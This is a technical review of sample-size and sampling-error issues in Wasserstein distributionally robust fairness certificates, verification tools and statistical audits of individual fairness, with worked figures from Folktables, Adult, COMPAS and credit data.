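*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a survey, describes the dimension-dependent rate as essentially optimal for a ball that must contain P, but notes that containing P is sufficient and not necessary for the guarantee. For p = 1, if P is within γ of Pₙ, then the average of every function with a slope of at most 1 differs by at most γ between the two distributions, but a certifier with one finished model needs this for only one function.

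Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, used this idea to obtain a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, for general losses. For p = 1 and a single loss with slope at most L, the population average exceeds the sample average by at most

L√(T ln(1/β) / n)

with probability at least 1 − β, where T reflects how spread out the population is. If the worst case over a ball of radius γ equals the sample average plus Lγ, then γ = √(T ln(1/β) / n) is enough to absorb the error. For a whole class of losses, the radius also depends on the flexibility of the class, and a remainder of order 1/n is left over.

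Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, removed the remainder and allowed losses with kinks. Their proof uses the dual bound κγ^p + E[h_κ(X)], where κ is the price per unit of shifting cost:

1. The sample average of h_κ may be lower than its population average. Le and Malick show that, with high probability, the shortfall is at most κα/√n for every relevant κ, where α is a constant.
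2. The sample's dual bound is therefore at least κ(γ^p − α/√n) + E[h_κ(X)].
3. This is the population's dual bound for a smaller budget, γ^p − α/√n.
4. Minimizing over κ shows that the sample's worst case for the budget γ^p is at least the population's worst case for the reduced budget.

In effect, the sampling error uses part of the budget. A certificate with γ^p > α/√n covers the population average if the sample is large enough.

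The rate does not depend on d, but it applies to the budget γ^p rather than the radius γ. For p = 2, γ² has to exceed α/√n, so the required radius shrinks only as n^(−1/4). The constant α is also very large. Its formula includes a lower limit on κ, and if that limit is 1 and there is a single loss between 0 and 1, α is about 197 at β = 0.05. For p = 1 and 1,000 people, the required radius is then 6.2. If no two people are more than 1 apart, a ball of radius 1 already contains every distribution. Reducing the required radius to 0.1 requires a sample of about 3.9 million people.

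### Whether a fairness violation meets the assumptions

Gao's result for p = 1, that the worst case equals the sample average plus Lγ, does not apply directly to violations. It assumes that inputs are unbounded and that the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate arbitrarily far away, but a violation never exceeds 1. The result for p = 2 requires a loss whose gradient changes smoothly, but a violation is a maximum over similar people, so it usually has kinks. The p = 2 result also requires a condition on P that fails if a yes/no feature separates people by a positive distance.

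Le and Malick's assumptions are closer to a certifier's setting. They require a closed, bounded set of inputs and a continuous loss. With the usual distances, the fairness violation is continuous for a continuous score but not for a yes/no decision, where it jumps at some point.

Even a valid certificate can be useless if the loss function has jumps. In an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, the whole population is at 0, where the loss is 0, and the loss is 1 at every positive value. The true average loss is 0, but the worst-case average loss over the ball is 1 for every positive radius.

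Le and Malick also assume that the transport cost between two different people is always positive. A fair distance that ignores gender violates this assumption, because two people who differ only in gender are at distance zero. A certifier can handle this by treating people at distance zero as one person and using the full width of the score range as the violation. These people have the same set of similar people, so the width is the same for all of them.

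The last condition concerns the critical radius, which is the average cost of moving a member of the population to the nearest point where the loss is highest. Le and Malick require the smallest critical radius over all models in the class to be positive. A model that gives everyone the same score has a violation of 0 everywhere, so the loss is highest at every point and the critical radius is 0. The theorem therefore excludes any class that contains such a model, for example linear models whose weights can all be zero.

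For a fixed model with yes/no violations, a certifier can avoid most of these assumptions. Let D be the greatest distance between two people, and let m be the one-sided margin √(ln(1/β) / (2n)). The earlier argument from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the shortfall in the sample average of max(0, 1 − κ × cost) to m. Because max(0, 1 − κ × cost) falls at rate κ over a range of at most D^p, the same argument limits the shortfall to κD^p m. The reduced budget in step 3 is then γ^p − D^p m. For D = 1 and p = 1, a certifier needs 150 people instead of 3.9 million to keep the reduction to 0.1.

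Even so, adding a margin of m to the original certificate is at least as good as enlarging the ball. Moving a share m of the sample to violations uses at most D^p m of the transport budget, so increasing the budget by that amount creates violations for at least another share m, until everyone has one. The larger ball's certificate is therefore at least the original certificate plus m, capped at 1.

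The increase in the worst case is often much larger. *From Fragile to Certified* analyzes the corresponding increase for group fairness when some people are right next to the decision boundary. For p = 1 and a small radius γ, the worst case grows at least in proportion to √γ, so a radius of order 1/√n adds an amount of order n^(−1/4). At n = 1,000, ignoring constants, this is 0.18, compared with 0.03 if the increase were proportional to γ.

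A larger ball can be a better choice than an added margin when violations vary little. If violations range from 0.10 to 0.15 across all possible people, the worst case over a ball of any radius is at most 0.15, whereas adding a margin can give a value above 0.15.

### One radius for sampling error and real change

In distributional individual fairness, γ describes how much the population may change after certification. If a certifier also uses γ to cover sampling error, less of it is left to cover that change.

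When the ball has to contain P, the two amounts add. If P is within γ₁ of Pₙ and the future population is within γ₂ of P, then by the triangle inequality the future population is within γ₁ + γ₂ of Pₙ. In the example with ten features, a lender that expects a change of up to 0.05 needs a radius of at least 0.278. With γ = γ₁, the certificate covers only the population the sample came from.

The newer results have the same limitation. For a fixed model with yes/no violations, D = 1, p = 1 and β = 0.05, a certificate with γ = 0.1 based on 1,000 people covers changes of up to 0.061. With 150 people, sampling error takes up the whole radius, so the certificate covers no change. For p = 2, the reduction applies to γ², which is only 0.01, so covering even the original population takes about 15,000 people.

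Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, state this trade-off in a formula. Let γₙ, which is of order 1/√n, be the part of the radius needed for sampling error. For p = 2, the sample's worst case covers every distribution Q with

W(P, Q)² ≤ γ(γ − γₙ).

If γ = γₙ, the right side is 0 and Q must equal P. If γₙ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the certificate covers changes of up to about 0.14. Azizian and colleagues assume a twice-differentiable loss and a convex set of inputs, so the formula does not apply to violations with kinks or to data with yes/no features.

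A certifier who adds a separate margin for sampling error, as in the earlier method with a fixed κ, can use all of γ to cover real change. This also makes γ easier to interpret. For instance, a radius estimated from differences between US states describes real change and includes no allowance for a small sample.

### How fairness research sets the radius

In *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used validation to choose the radius from 50 values between 0.00005 and 0.5. They measured group unfairness as the difference between two groups' true positive rates (the share of people with a positive label whom the model approves). They trained logistic regressions on 150 records to limit error and a related unfairness measure over a Wasserstein ball.

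The benefit varied between data sets. On COMPAS, adding the ball to the same fairness penalty reduced the average difference in true positive rates from 0.24 to 0.11, but accuracy fell from 65% to 58%. On a data set about drug use, the difference fell from 0.08 to 0.03 with no loss of accuracy, and on Adult it stayed at 0.06.

These results do not make the ball a confidence region. Taskesen and colleagues describe it as containing P with high confidence, but they also require each combination of group and label to have the same share as in the sample. Unless the population has exactly those shares, P is outside the ball at any radius. The same problem arises in *From Fragile to Certified*, where changing a person's group or label has infinite transport cost.

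*From Fragile to Certified* therefore relies on a bound for the worst-case value, which builds on Le and Malick's theorem. With probability at least 1 − β, the worst case over the sample's ball is at least the population's group disparity, for all classifiers in the class, if

n > max(16(α + b)²/ρ₀², α²/γ²).

Here α and b are constants, and ρ₀ measures how far people are from the decision boundary. Le and Malick's theorem doesn't cover infinite costs or a score that jumps at the boundary, so this extension needs its own proof.

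The statement covers the original population but not shifted versions of it. A second result shows that the sample's worst case at radius γ is at most the population's worst case at radius γ + α/√n, so the certificate is not too high. The paper concludes from this that enlarging the radius by α/√n makes the sample's figure an upper bound on the population's worst case. But that conclusion requires an inequality in the opposite direction, and proving it needs something like step 4 of Le and Malick's argument.

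The paper reports an experiment on home-equity credit applications. Each of 10,000 runs drew 1,000 records, trained a support vector machine on them and computed the worst case for γ = 0.01 and p = 2. The worst case usually exceeded the disparity on the full data set, even though the audit used the training records. This is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain it, because with 1,000 people and γ = 0.01, the condition on n holds only if α is below 0.32, far less than the 197 calculated above for a single loss.

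*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) applies the approach to individual fairness. It uses a fair distance that is zero between a person and their counterfactual twin, who is the same person with a different protected attribute and all the changes that would follow from it. In one example, being male raises education by 1 unit, and income depends on both gender and education. The twin of a man with education 1 and income 1 is a woman with education 0 and income −2. The two are far apart under an ordinary distance, but their fair distance is zero.

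Ehyaei and colleagues keep the radius fixed and bound the sampling error separately. Their theorem limits the gap between the learned model's worst-case loss in the population and that of the best model in the class. This bound has one term that shrinks as 1/√n and another for error in the estimated fair distance, which can shrink more slowly. The constants are large here too. With 1,000 people, p = 1, a known fair distance and all scale constants equal to 1, the bound is at least 3.2, although the loss ranges only from 0 to 1. The theorem also doesn't bound the best model's own violations.

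They tested logistic regressions on Adult, COMPAS and synthetic data with 100 random seeds, and measured the share of people for whom someone within a set fair distance receives a different decision. Their method gave a lower share than ordinary training and two other robust methods at both distances tested, 0.05 and 0.01. It was slightly less accurate than ordinary training.

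## Experiments: certificates computed on census and credit data

Wicker and colleagues tested their certificates on six data sets. Adult, German Credit and Credit (where the task is to predict default) are long-standing benchmarks. The other three come from Folktables, a collection of prediction tasks built from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2015 to 2021. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 in Income, has a job in Employ, and has health insurance in Coverage. Gender is the protected attribute in all six.

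The main comparison uses the three Folktables tasks and networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each. Wicker and colleagues measured accuracy on the whole test set and computed certificates for 1,000 test individuals. By default, they set the similarity threshold δ to 0.05 and the Wasserstein radius γ to 0.1. An appendix lists δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.025 for the base models, but these values may apply only to training. If the published certificates also used them, they cover a population shift only a quarter as large as the default.

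### Training for a certificate

Certified training tightens the loose interval bounds of an ordinary network by adding the bound to the training objective:

training loss = prediction loss + α × fairness term,

where α sets the importance of fairness relative to accuracy. The bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce them like any other loss. Training then does two things at once: it makes the model treat similar people more alike, and it favors weights for which interval arithmetic is tight.

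Wicker and colleagues compared five ways of training:

- **Gender removed:** ordinary training without the gender feature.
- **Sensitive subspace robustness:** the method of Yurochkin and colleagues, which trains on damaging shifts that the learned fair distance treats as small. It does not use certified bounds.
- **Local penalty:** the fairness term is the average local certificate.
- **Lower-bound penalty:** the fairness term is the worst average violation that a gradient search can find within the Wasserstein budget.
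- **Upper-bound penalty:** the fairness term is the certified worst case itself.

The upper-bound penalty is the strictest, but early in training the bound can be too loose to give the optimizer much guidance. Wicker and colleagues therefore offer the lower-bound penalty as a compromise.

This approach takes much less computation than earlier certified training with exact solvers. Wicker and colleagues used the lower-bound penalty to train networks of up to 4,096 neurons in under an hour on a laptop.

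### Accuracy and certified violation

Each cell below gives accuracy first and then the certified worst-case average violation:

| Training | Income | Employ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender removed | 0.820 / 1.000 | 0.809 / 0.999 | 0.721 / 1.000 |
| Sensitive subspace robustness | 0.782 / 0.995 | 0.743 / 0.639 | 0.709 / 0.899 |
| Local penalty | 0.771 / 0.130 | 0.743 / 0.178 | 0.699 / 0.288 |
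| Lower-bound penalty | 0.763 / 0.095 | 0.738 / 0.091 | 0.698 / 0.136 |
| Upper-bound penalty | 0.725 / 0.042 | 0.724 / 0.067 | 0.681 / 0.071 |

On Income, the strictest training lowers accuracy by 9.5 percentage points compared with removing gender. The loss of accuracy varies a lot between methods. On Employ, sensitive subspace robustness and the local penalty have the same accuracy, but their certificates are 0.639 and 0.178 respectively. On Coverage, replacing the local penalty with the lower-bound penalty halves the certificate and lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points.

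The first row's certificate of 1.000 is true of every model, so it does not show that removing gender produces an unfair model. This model may be much fairer than interval arithmetic can prove.

### What 1,000 people can support

Wicker and colleagues' lemma gives a sampling margin of 0.043 for 1,000 people at a failure probability of 5%, which is slightly larger than the best certificate on Income, 0.042. The lemma concerns the average over repeated samples, so a claim about the population needs the one-sided margin derived earlier, 0.045, plus 0.001 for the restriction to equally weighted points. Adding these to the certificate gives an upper limit of about 0.088 on the population's worst case, provided that the solver found the global maximum.

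On all three tasks, the certificates from the local penalty are at least 0.46 lower than those from sensitive subspace robustness, a larger gap than any plausible sampling error could explain. Sampling error therefore does not change the main conclusion that training with certified bounds produces models whose fairness one can prove much more tightly.

Comparisons among the three penalties are less certain. If each of two certificates can be off by about 0.045, they have to differ by about 0.09 before we can tell from the sample which population value is lower. The upper-bound penalty improves on the lower-bound penalty by 0.053 on Income, 0.024 on Employ and 0.065 on Coverage, all of which are too small. A lender who chose the upper-bound penalty on Income would give up 3.8 points of accuracy for an improvement that cannot be confirmed with a sample of 1,000 people. A sample of about 3,000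 would be enough to confirm a difference of 0.053, and Folktables has millions of records.

The difference between the local penalty and the lower-bound penalty is large enough on Coverage (0.152), but not on Income (0.035) or Employ (0.087).

Average local certificates, which allow for no population shift, support a finer ranking of the penalties. On Income they are 0.076 for the local penalty, 0.035 for the lower-bound penalty and 0.002 for the upper-bound penalty. By Chernoff's bound, with a failure probability of 2.5% for each limit, the population average is above 0.055 for the local penalty, between 0.021 and 0.053 for the lower-bound penalty, and below 0.009 for the upper-bound penalty. These ranges do not overlap, so the stricter penalties reduce the average local certificate, although the sample cannot confirm the same ranking for the worst case.

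### Sampling, optimization and looseness compared

The solver may also stop short of the global maximum. In the earlier convergence tests, which used 50 people, it fell short of the grid search's reference value by as much as 0.033. In another run it finished 0.113 above the reference, so the grid search had missed the maximum by at least that much. The true optimization errors may therefore be larger than the measured shortfalls.

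An error of 0.033 would be serious for a certificate of 0.042, but the values in these tests were typically about 0.3. If the error shrinks in proportion to the certificate, it would be about 0.005 for the best Income model. However, the solver has to choose 1,000 radii in the main experiments instead of 50, which may be harder.

How loose the certificate is depends heavily on how the network was trained. The true violation cannot be negative, so the certificate for the best Income model is loose by at most 0.042. For the model without gender, it could be loose by anywhere from 0 to nearly 1. Wicker and colleagues also measured the gap between their upper and lower bounds on a small network with two layers of 16 neurons. As γ rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the gap grew to almost a factor of ten. Part of that gap may come from the gradient search used for the lower bound, which can miss the worst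 shift.

| Error | Size in these experiments | Effect on the certificate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | about 0.045 for 1,000 people | too low or too high | more people |
| Optimization | up to 0.033 below the reference, with 50 people | too low | a better solver or the dual bound |
| Looseness | at most 0.042 for the best Income model, possibly near 1 for an ordinary network | too high | certified training or tighter bounds |

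The looseness of an ordinary network's certificate can be so large that sampling error hardly matters. When the certificate is near 0.04, looseness, sampling error and optimization error can all be of similar size. The last two deserve the most attention because they make a certificate falsely reassuring. Optimization error is the easier of the two to remove, because the dual bound is valid even if the solver stops early.

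The table omits one possible error because the published figures don't show how large it is. The box in Wicker and colleagues' appendix is too narrow in the sensitive directions. If the experiments used it, the certificates leave out many similar people and may be too low.

### Other states and other years

Wicker and colleagues trained models on California data and applied them to other states to test whether certificates with γ above zero still hold when the population changes.

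They estimated γ by computing the Wasserstein distance between the records of each pair of states. They give worst-case values of 0.15 for Employ and 0.4 for Coverage, but in the figure caption they describe the chosen radius as the upper quartile of the distances. If the caption is right, up to a quarter of the pairs are farther apart than the certificate allows.

This kind of estimate tends to be too high. Two finite samples from the same population differ, so the distance between them is positive even when the population hasn't changed. In the earlier example with ten evenly spread features, two samples of 1,000 people from one population would be at least 0.228 apart on average. Overestimating γ is the safer error, because the certificate then covers more than the real change.

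For each state, Wicker and colleagues then plotted the local certificates of its residents beside the two bounds computed from California. The upper bound was somewhat too high but reasonably tight, especially for networks with certified training. The lower bound closely followed the worst local certificate observed in any state. The local certificates are themselves upper bounds on the violations.

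A correct upper bound must pass this test for any state whose sample lies within γ of the California sample. The theorem covers the observed certificates as well as the true violations, because enlarging a person's region by the distance moved always gives an interval at least as wide as the one around the new position. For states within γ, the test can therefore reveal a programming mistake or a solver that stopped too early, but it gives little evidence about whether γ was a good guess. Only states farther away could test that guess.

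The main results also include the highest average local certificate over a set of observed shifts in state or survey year. In all 15 combinations of task and training method, this figure is no higher than the certified worst case. The smallest nonzero gap is for the lower-bound penalty on Coverage, where the observed figure is 0.128 and the certified one is 0.136.

With the upper-bound penalty, the average local certificate on Coverage is 0.000 to three decimal places, but it rises to 0.042 under the worst observed shift. Chernoff's bound limits the original population's average to 0.005 at 95% confidence, so an auditor with only the original sample could be right about that population and still badly wrong about a shifted one. If each shifted sample also has 1,000 people, the increase is too large to be sampling error, since the population average under the worst shift is above 0.02 even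 after correcting for picking the worst of 50 shifts.

### Survey weights and households

Equal weights are appropriate if the records are independent random draws from the population of interest. Census survey data are not such draws.

For the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau selects addresses and collects data on everyone who lives at each one. It samples some areas more heavily than others, and some kinds of household respond less often. Each person's record therefore comes with a weight, roughly the number of residents the record represents. Adult, which comes from a 1994 census survey, has a similar weight in the column *fnlwgt*.

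An average with equal weights describes the people in the file. To describe the residents of a state, a certifier has to use the survey weights:

weighted average = Σ wᵢu(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose half of the 1,000 records have a weight of 50 and an average certificate of 0.02, and the other half have a weight of 150 and an average certificate of 0.10. The equal-weight average is 0.06, but the average for residents is 0.08. A larger sample from the same file would not remove this difference.

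Unequal weights also increase the sampling error. If the weights are fixed, Hoeffding's inequality applies with n replaced by (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², which is 800 here, so the two-sided margin rises from 0.043 to 0.048. A simpler solution is to draw the 1,000 people from the file with probabilities proportional to their weights. The unweighted average over these people then estimates the weighted average for the whole file, with the usual margin of 0.043. The file has its own sampling error, but this is small when it contains hundreds of thousands of people.

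The pandemic disrupted the 2020 survey so much that the Census Bureau released the one-year data as experimental, with specially adjusted weights. If a certifier ignores the weights when comparing years, a change in who responded can look like a change in the population.

Households are less of a problem for the average. If a file has 200,000 people and each lives with one other person in the file, a random sample of 1,000 people contains only about 2.5 pairs of housemates. The sampled people are then close to independent, unlike in a sample of whole households.

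Randomly dividing records into training and test sets separates many housemates. If 80% of the records go to training, a test person with one housemate in the file has an 80% chance that the housemate is in the training data. Housemates often share features such as race and marital status, so the test people may resemble the training people more closely than new applicants would. Assigning each household entirely to one set prevents this.

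### Verified shares of sampled people

Some verification tools report the share of sampled people for whom they can prove fairness, so the sampling error is easy to calculate with a binomial interval. *FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that *NNV3* now includes. To check counterfactual fairness, the tool switches a person's protected attribute, leaves everything else unchanged and tests whether the decision stays the same. To check individual fairness, it also lets the numerical features vary by up to ε. If the tool cannot resolve a person's case in time, that person counts as unverified.

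They tested 100 people drawn at random from each data set, with three networks per data set. The intervals below are 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the counterfactual results:

| Data | Verified share | 95% interval | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89% | 81–94% | 84.7% |
| Adult | 87% | 79–93% | 84.8% |
| Adult | 88% | 80–94% | 84.5% |
| German Credit | 74% | 64–82% | 76.0% |
| German Credit | 77% | 68–85% | 74.7% |
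| German Credit | 74% | 64–82% | 74.0% |
| Bank Marketing | 89% | 81–94% | 89.0% |
| Bank Marketing | 85% | 76–91% | 88.8% |
| Bank Marketing | 84% | 75–91% | 88.7% |

In *NNV3* (September 2026), Tumlin and colleagues report counterfactual shares of 89% and 87% on Adult but don't state the sample size. Both figures match the 2024 results for networks of the same size, so the sample was probably 100 people again. If so, the data are consistent with true shares anywhere from 79% to 94% and can't show which network is fairer.

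For individual fairness at ε = 0.10, *NNV3* verifies 22% of people for the smaller network (interval 14–31%) and 27% for the larger one (19–37%). These intervals overlap, so the steeper decline that Tumlin and colleagues observe for the smaller network could also be due to chance.

Small samples are understandable when each proof is slow. At ε = 0.10, the larger network takes 98.7 seconds per person, which is almost three hours for 100 people and 27 hours for 1,000. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that integer-programming solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, but still consider scalability an important challenge. There is less reason to use a small sample for the counterfactual check, which takes 0.78 seconds per person on the smaller network. Checking 1,000 people would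 take only 13 minutes and would narrow the interval around 89% to about 87–91%.

It is also unclear what the verified shares measure. In the table, every network's accuracy lies within the interval for its verified share. VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, the developers' documentation, defines a person as verified if the decision stays the same as the model's original prediction. But VeriVITAL's tutorial code of the same title compares the decision with the recorded label, so anyone the model misclassifies counts as unverified, even if the protected attribute has no effect on the decision. If the experiments used the same comparison, the shares would mostly reflect accuracy, and the models could be considerably fairer than they appear.

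The 2024 experiments also compared networks before and after adversarial debiasing, a training method that penalizes a model when a second network can infer the protected attribute from its outputs. Debiasing improved all three measures of group fairness for each Adult network, but the verified shares were generally lower. Tumlin and colleagues suggest that debiasing may work on the observed people and fail in the regions around them, where there are few training records. This is plausible, but a modest drop is weak evidence because, with 100 people, a verified share of 50% has an interval of 40–60%.

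*NNV3* also has a probabilistic mode for networks too large for exact proofs, although the fairness experiments do not use it. This mode samples inputs and constructs a set that contains the outputs of at least 99.9% of inputs, with 99.9% confidence. It would be a poor substitute for a local certificate, because the similar people whom the network treats worst could be among the 0.1% left out.

### Repairing a network on 100 people

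Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, measured unfairness on both a small sample and the complete data set, so comparing the two results shows the sampling error. They call a person unfairly treated if changing only a protected attribute can change the decision. There are so few possible changes that they could try them all, so each figure is exact for the people it covers.

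For each data set, the sample was 100 people drawn at random from the training records. On Adult, with age as the protected attribute, the original network treated 14% of the sample unfairly, compared with 21.64% of all 48,842 people. The sample figure was almost eight points too low, but its 95% binomial interval of 8–22% contains the full figure. The interval contains the full figure in all nine tests with a single protected attribute.

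The repair has two steps. The first adjusts the earlier layers of the network to narrow their interval bounds around each of the 100 people. The second changes the weights of the last layer as little as possible while ensuring that each of the 100 people receives the same decision as everyone similar to them. An integer program solves this problem, using bounds that account for how the neurons depend on one another. The repair takes 18 seconds on average and lowers accuracy by 2.3 points.

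After the repair, none of the 100 people is treated unfairly in any test. The repair was designed to produce zero on exactly these people, so this result does not put the population rate below 3.0% at 95% confidence, as 0 out of 100 would for a fixed model and a new sample.

On the full data sets, the repaired networks treat between 0% and 1.48% of people unfairly when there is one protected attribute. With two, the share rises to 3.13% on Adult (gender and age) and 3.68% on COMPAS (race and age). Both exceed the 3.0% limit that a careless auditor would have reported. The repair still carries over well to the full data, since the original networks treated 23% and 56% of people unfairly in these two cases.

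Ma and colleagues also tested 100,000 artificial inputs drawn at random from all possible feature values. Before the repair, on Adult with age as the protected attribute, the model treated 3.65% of these inputs unfairly, compared with 21.64% of actual records. On German Credit with gender as the protected attribute, the figures were 7.43% of random inputs and 2.60% of records. *FairQuant* (2024) computes a provably fair percentage of the whole input domain, without using a sample of observed people. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that such a percentage can differ greatly, in either direction, from the share of real people whom a model treats fairly.

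## Statistical audits: confidence intervals for individual unfairness

The tools in these experiments need a network's weights, which an outside auditor often cannot access. The auditor may only be able to submit records and read the model's answers. A statistical audit can still use those answers to estimate how unfair the model is, with a confidence interval for the sampling error. The interval is usually an approximation that improves as the sample grows.

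### The increase in error between similar people

Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, measure unfairness by how much a model's average loss can rise when similar people replace the original ones. For a population distribution P, the audit value is

A(P) = max over Q of {average loss under Q − average loss under P}.

Here Q can be any distribution reached from P by moving people an average squared fair distance of at most γ², without changing anyone's true label. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, A(P) is an increase in the error rate. The auditor computes A(Pₙ), the same quantity for the n people in the audit data.

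The method resembles a correspondence study, in which researchers send employers matched resumes that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. Here a computer searches for the most damaging matches. Xue and colleagues assume a finite list of possible records, so features such as age must first be divided into bands. A linear program can then find the exact maximum.

### Why the error may not follow a bell curve

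Wasserstein duality rewrites the audit value as a minimum over the price κ of moving people:

A(P) = min over κ ≥ 0 of {κγ² + E[g_κ(Z)]}.

Z is a random person from P, and g_κ(z) is the largest increase in loss from moving a person at z, minus the price of the move. For a fixed κ, the sample version is an ordinary average, so its error is approximately normal in large samples. But the best κ also depends on the sample. Xue and colleagues prove a result that we can write as

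√n (A(Pₙ) − A(P)) → min over κ in K of G_κ,

where K is the set of prices that are best for the population. The G_κ are normal variables with mean zero and the same variances and covariances as the scores g_κ(Z). If only one price is best, the limit is normal. If several prices tie, the limit is the smallest of several normal variables, which generally isn't normal.

The earlier example with a vulnerable half of the population has such a tie. Half the people can move into an error at cost c, the other half never can, and the budget is exactly c/2. Every price from 0 to 1/c then gives the correct value, 0.5. The limit is a normal variable G with standard deviation 0.5 at price 0, and is 0 at price 1/c. The scaled error therefore behaves like min(G, 0), which is zero half the time and negative otherwise.

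Ties can occur even when the budget constraint is not redundant, although Xue and colleagues say they occur only when it is. Suppose that a quarter of the population can move into an error at cost 1, another quarter can at cost 2, and the budget is 0.25. The budget covers exactly the first quarter, and all prices from 0.5 to 1 are tied for best. The constraint is not redundant, because a larger budget would raise the audit value. Exact ties are unusual, but a near-tie can distort the distribution in a sample of ordinary size.

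### Replacing the ordinary bootstrap

The auditor has to estimate the limiting distribution because it depends on the unknown P. The ordinary bootstrap draws n people from the sample with replacement, recomputes the audit value, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results estimates the sampling error, but when there is a tie, this can fail at any sample size.

Suppose that a sample of 1,000 from the population above contains 516 vulnerable people, one standard deviation more than expected. About 85% of bootstrap samples then contain at least 500 and give a value of 0.5, whereas a fresh sample from the population would do so about 51% of the time. If the original sample contained 484 vulnerable people, 16% of bootstrap samples would give this value. A larger sample doesn't remove the distortion, because the spread of the bootstrap shares shrinks as fast as the gap between the observed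 share and one half.

Xue and colleagues use two replacements. The first is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws only m people each time, with m growing much more slowly than n. Their rule of thumb is m = 2√n, or about 63 for a sample of 1,000. The bootstrap shares then vary so much that the gap between 516 and 500 hardly matters, and the 85% falls to about 60%. To get an interval for the full sample, the auditor multiplies the spread by √(m/n).

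The other replacement is a numerical bootstrap, which adds small, normally distributed noise to the observed frequencies and measures how the audit value changes. Both methods are correct in the limit of large samples, but neither is guaranteed to be correct for a particular sample size n.

### The COMPAS audit

Xue and colleagues applied the audit to classifiers trained on the COMPAS data to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They describe the results as revealing bias in COMPAS, Northpointe's commercial risk score. But they trained the audited classifiers themselves, so the results do not measure bias in Northpointe's tool.

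Each of the 50 repetitions used 70% of the records for training and 30% for the audit. Two people were at distance zero if they differed only in race or gender, and infinitely far apart otherwise. The tolerance was 0.0365, the midpoint of various estimates of the share of US prisoners who are innocent. The idea is that unfairness should add no more error than the justice system already has.

The group gap is how much the rate of favorable predictions differs between groups. The averages over the repetitions were as follows.

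| Training | Audit value | 95% interval | Group gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.18 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Reweighted training records | 0.15 | 0.13–0.17 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Features transformed to hide the group | 0.07 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Penalized logistic regression | 0.02 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

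The ordinary model fails because its whole interval is above 0.0365. All three methods designed for group fairness reduce the group gap but have higher audit values than the ordinary model. Reweighting gives race a large coefficient, which balances the groups by treating otherwise identical people differently.

The last model uses a penalty on large coefficients, which can remove some features. Xue and colleagues chose the penalty's strength on validation data, keeping only settings that the test did not reject, and then audited the model on separate data. The setting they show in detail drops gender but keeps race, so a model that passes the audit can still use protected attributes.

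The audit can also show where the unfairness occurs. One audit of the ordinary model found 31 Black men and 19 white men over 45 whom the model correctly labeled as reoffenders but would have labeled as non-reoffenders if they had been women, in most cases white women.

This fair distance is zero for every permitted change, so the penalty weight κ has no effect. The audit value is the share of people whom the model classifies correctly but would misclassify if their race or gender were different. This share is an average of yes/no scores, so its limiting distribution is normal and the ordinary bootstrap would also have worked.

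That share leaves out some unequal treatment. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a Black man will reoffend, but would predict the opposite for a white woman with the same record. Replacing him with her would lower the error, so he adds nothing to the audit value. The ordinary model misclassifies 33% of people, so the share whose prediction depends on race or gender could be anywhere from 6% to 39%.

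### Continuous features and the Adult audit

With continuous features, nobody can list all the similar people, and a search for the worst one may stop at a poor answer. Maity and colleagues therefore define the audit in terms of the search itself. Starting from a person x₀ with label y, the auditor repeats the step

x ← x + η · gradient of {loss(x, y) − κ d(x, x₀)²}

a set number of times, with a small step size η and a fixed κ. The result is a similar person on whom the model does worse. If the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss ratio is 2.5. The auditor needs the model's gradients for this, so the method is better suited to internal audits.

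With κ fixed, the ratios are independent, so their average S has an approximately normal error in large samples, provided they have a finite variance. With sample standard deviation V, the 95% interval is

S ± 1.96 V/√n.

The test rejects fairness if the one-sided lower limit, S − 1.645 V/√n, exceeds a tolerance. Maity and colleagues set the tolerance at 1.25, by analogy with a US employment guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

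The audits covered four kinds of model on the Adult dataset, using ten random splits with about 9,000 people in each test set. The limits below are averages over the splits. The last column replaces the loss ratio with the error rate after the search divided by the error rate before it.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Lower limit, loss ratio | Splits rejected | Lower limit, error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
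| Ordinary network | 0.817 | 3.676 | 10 of 10 | 2.262 |
| Sensitive directions removed from the data | 0.825 | 1.660 | 9 of 10 | 1.800 |
| Group-fairness training | 0.800 | 5.712 | 10 of 10 | 3.275 |
| Individual-fairness training | 0.765 | 1.021 | 0 of 10 | 1.081 |

Group-fairness training reduced the gender gap in error rates from 0.151 to 0.001 but increased the loss ratio. This agrees with the COMPAS results of Xue and colleagues. However, Maity and colleagues found in their own COMPAS experiment that group-fairness training lowered the limit from 2.385 to 1.763, although the test still rejected the model in every split.

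### A fair distance learned from the test data

For the Adult audit, Maity and colleagues learned the fair distance from the same test people whose loss ratios they averaged. They wanted to audit the models on data not used in training. But the search uses the distance, so each person's ratio depends on everyone in the test set. Their theorem requires the model to be independent of the audit data, and its proof also treats the distance as fixed, so the theorem does not guarantee the normal interval's coverage here.

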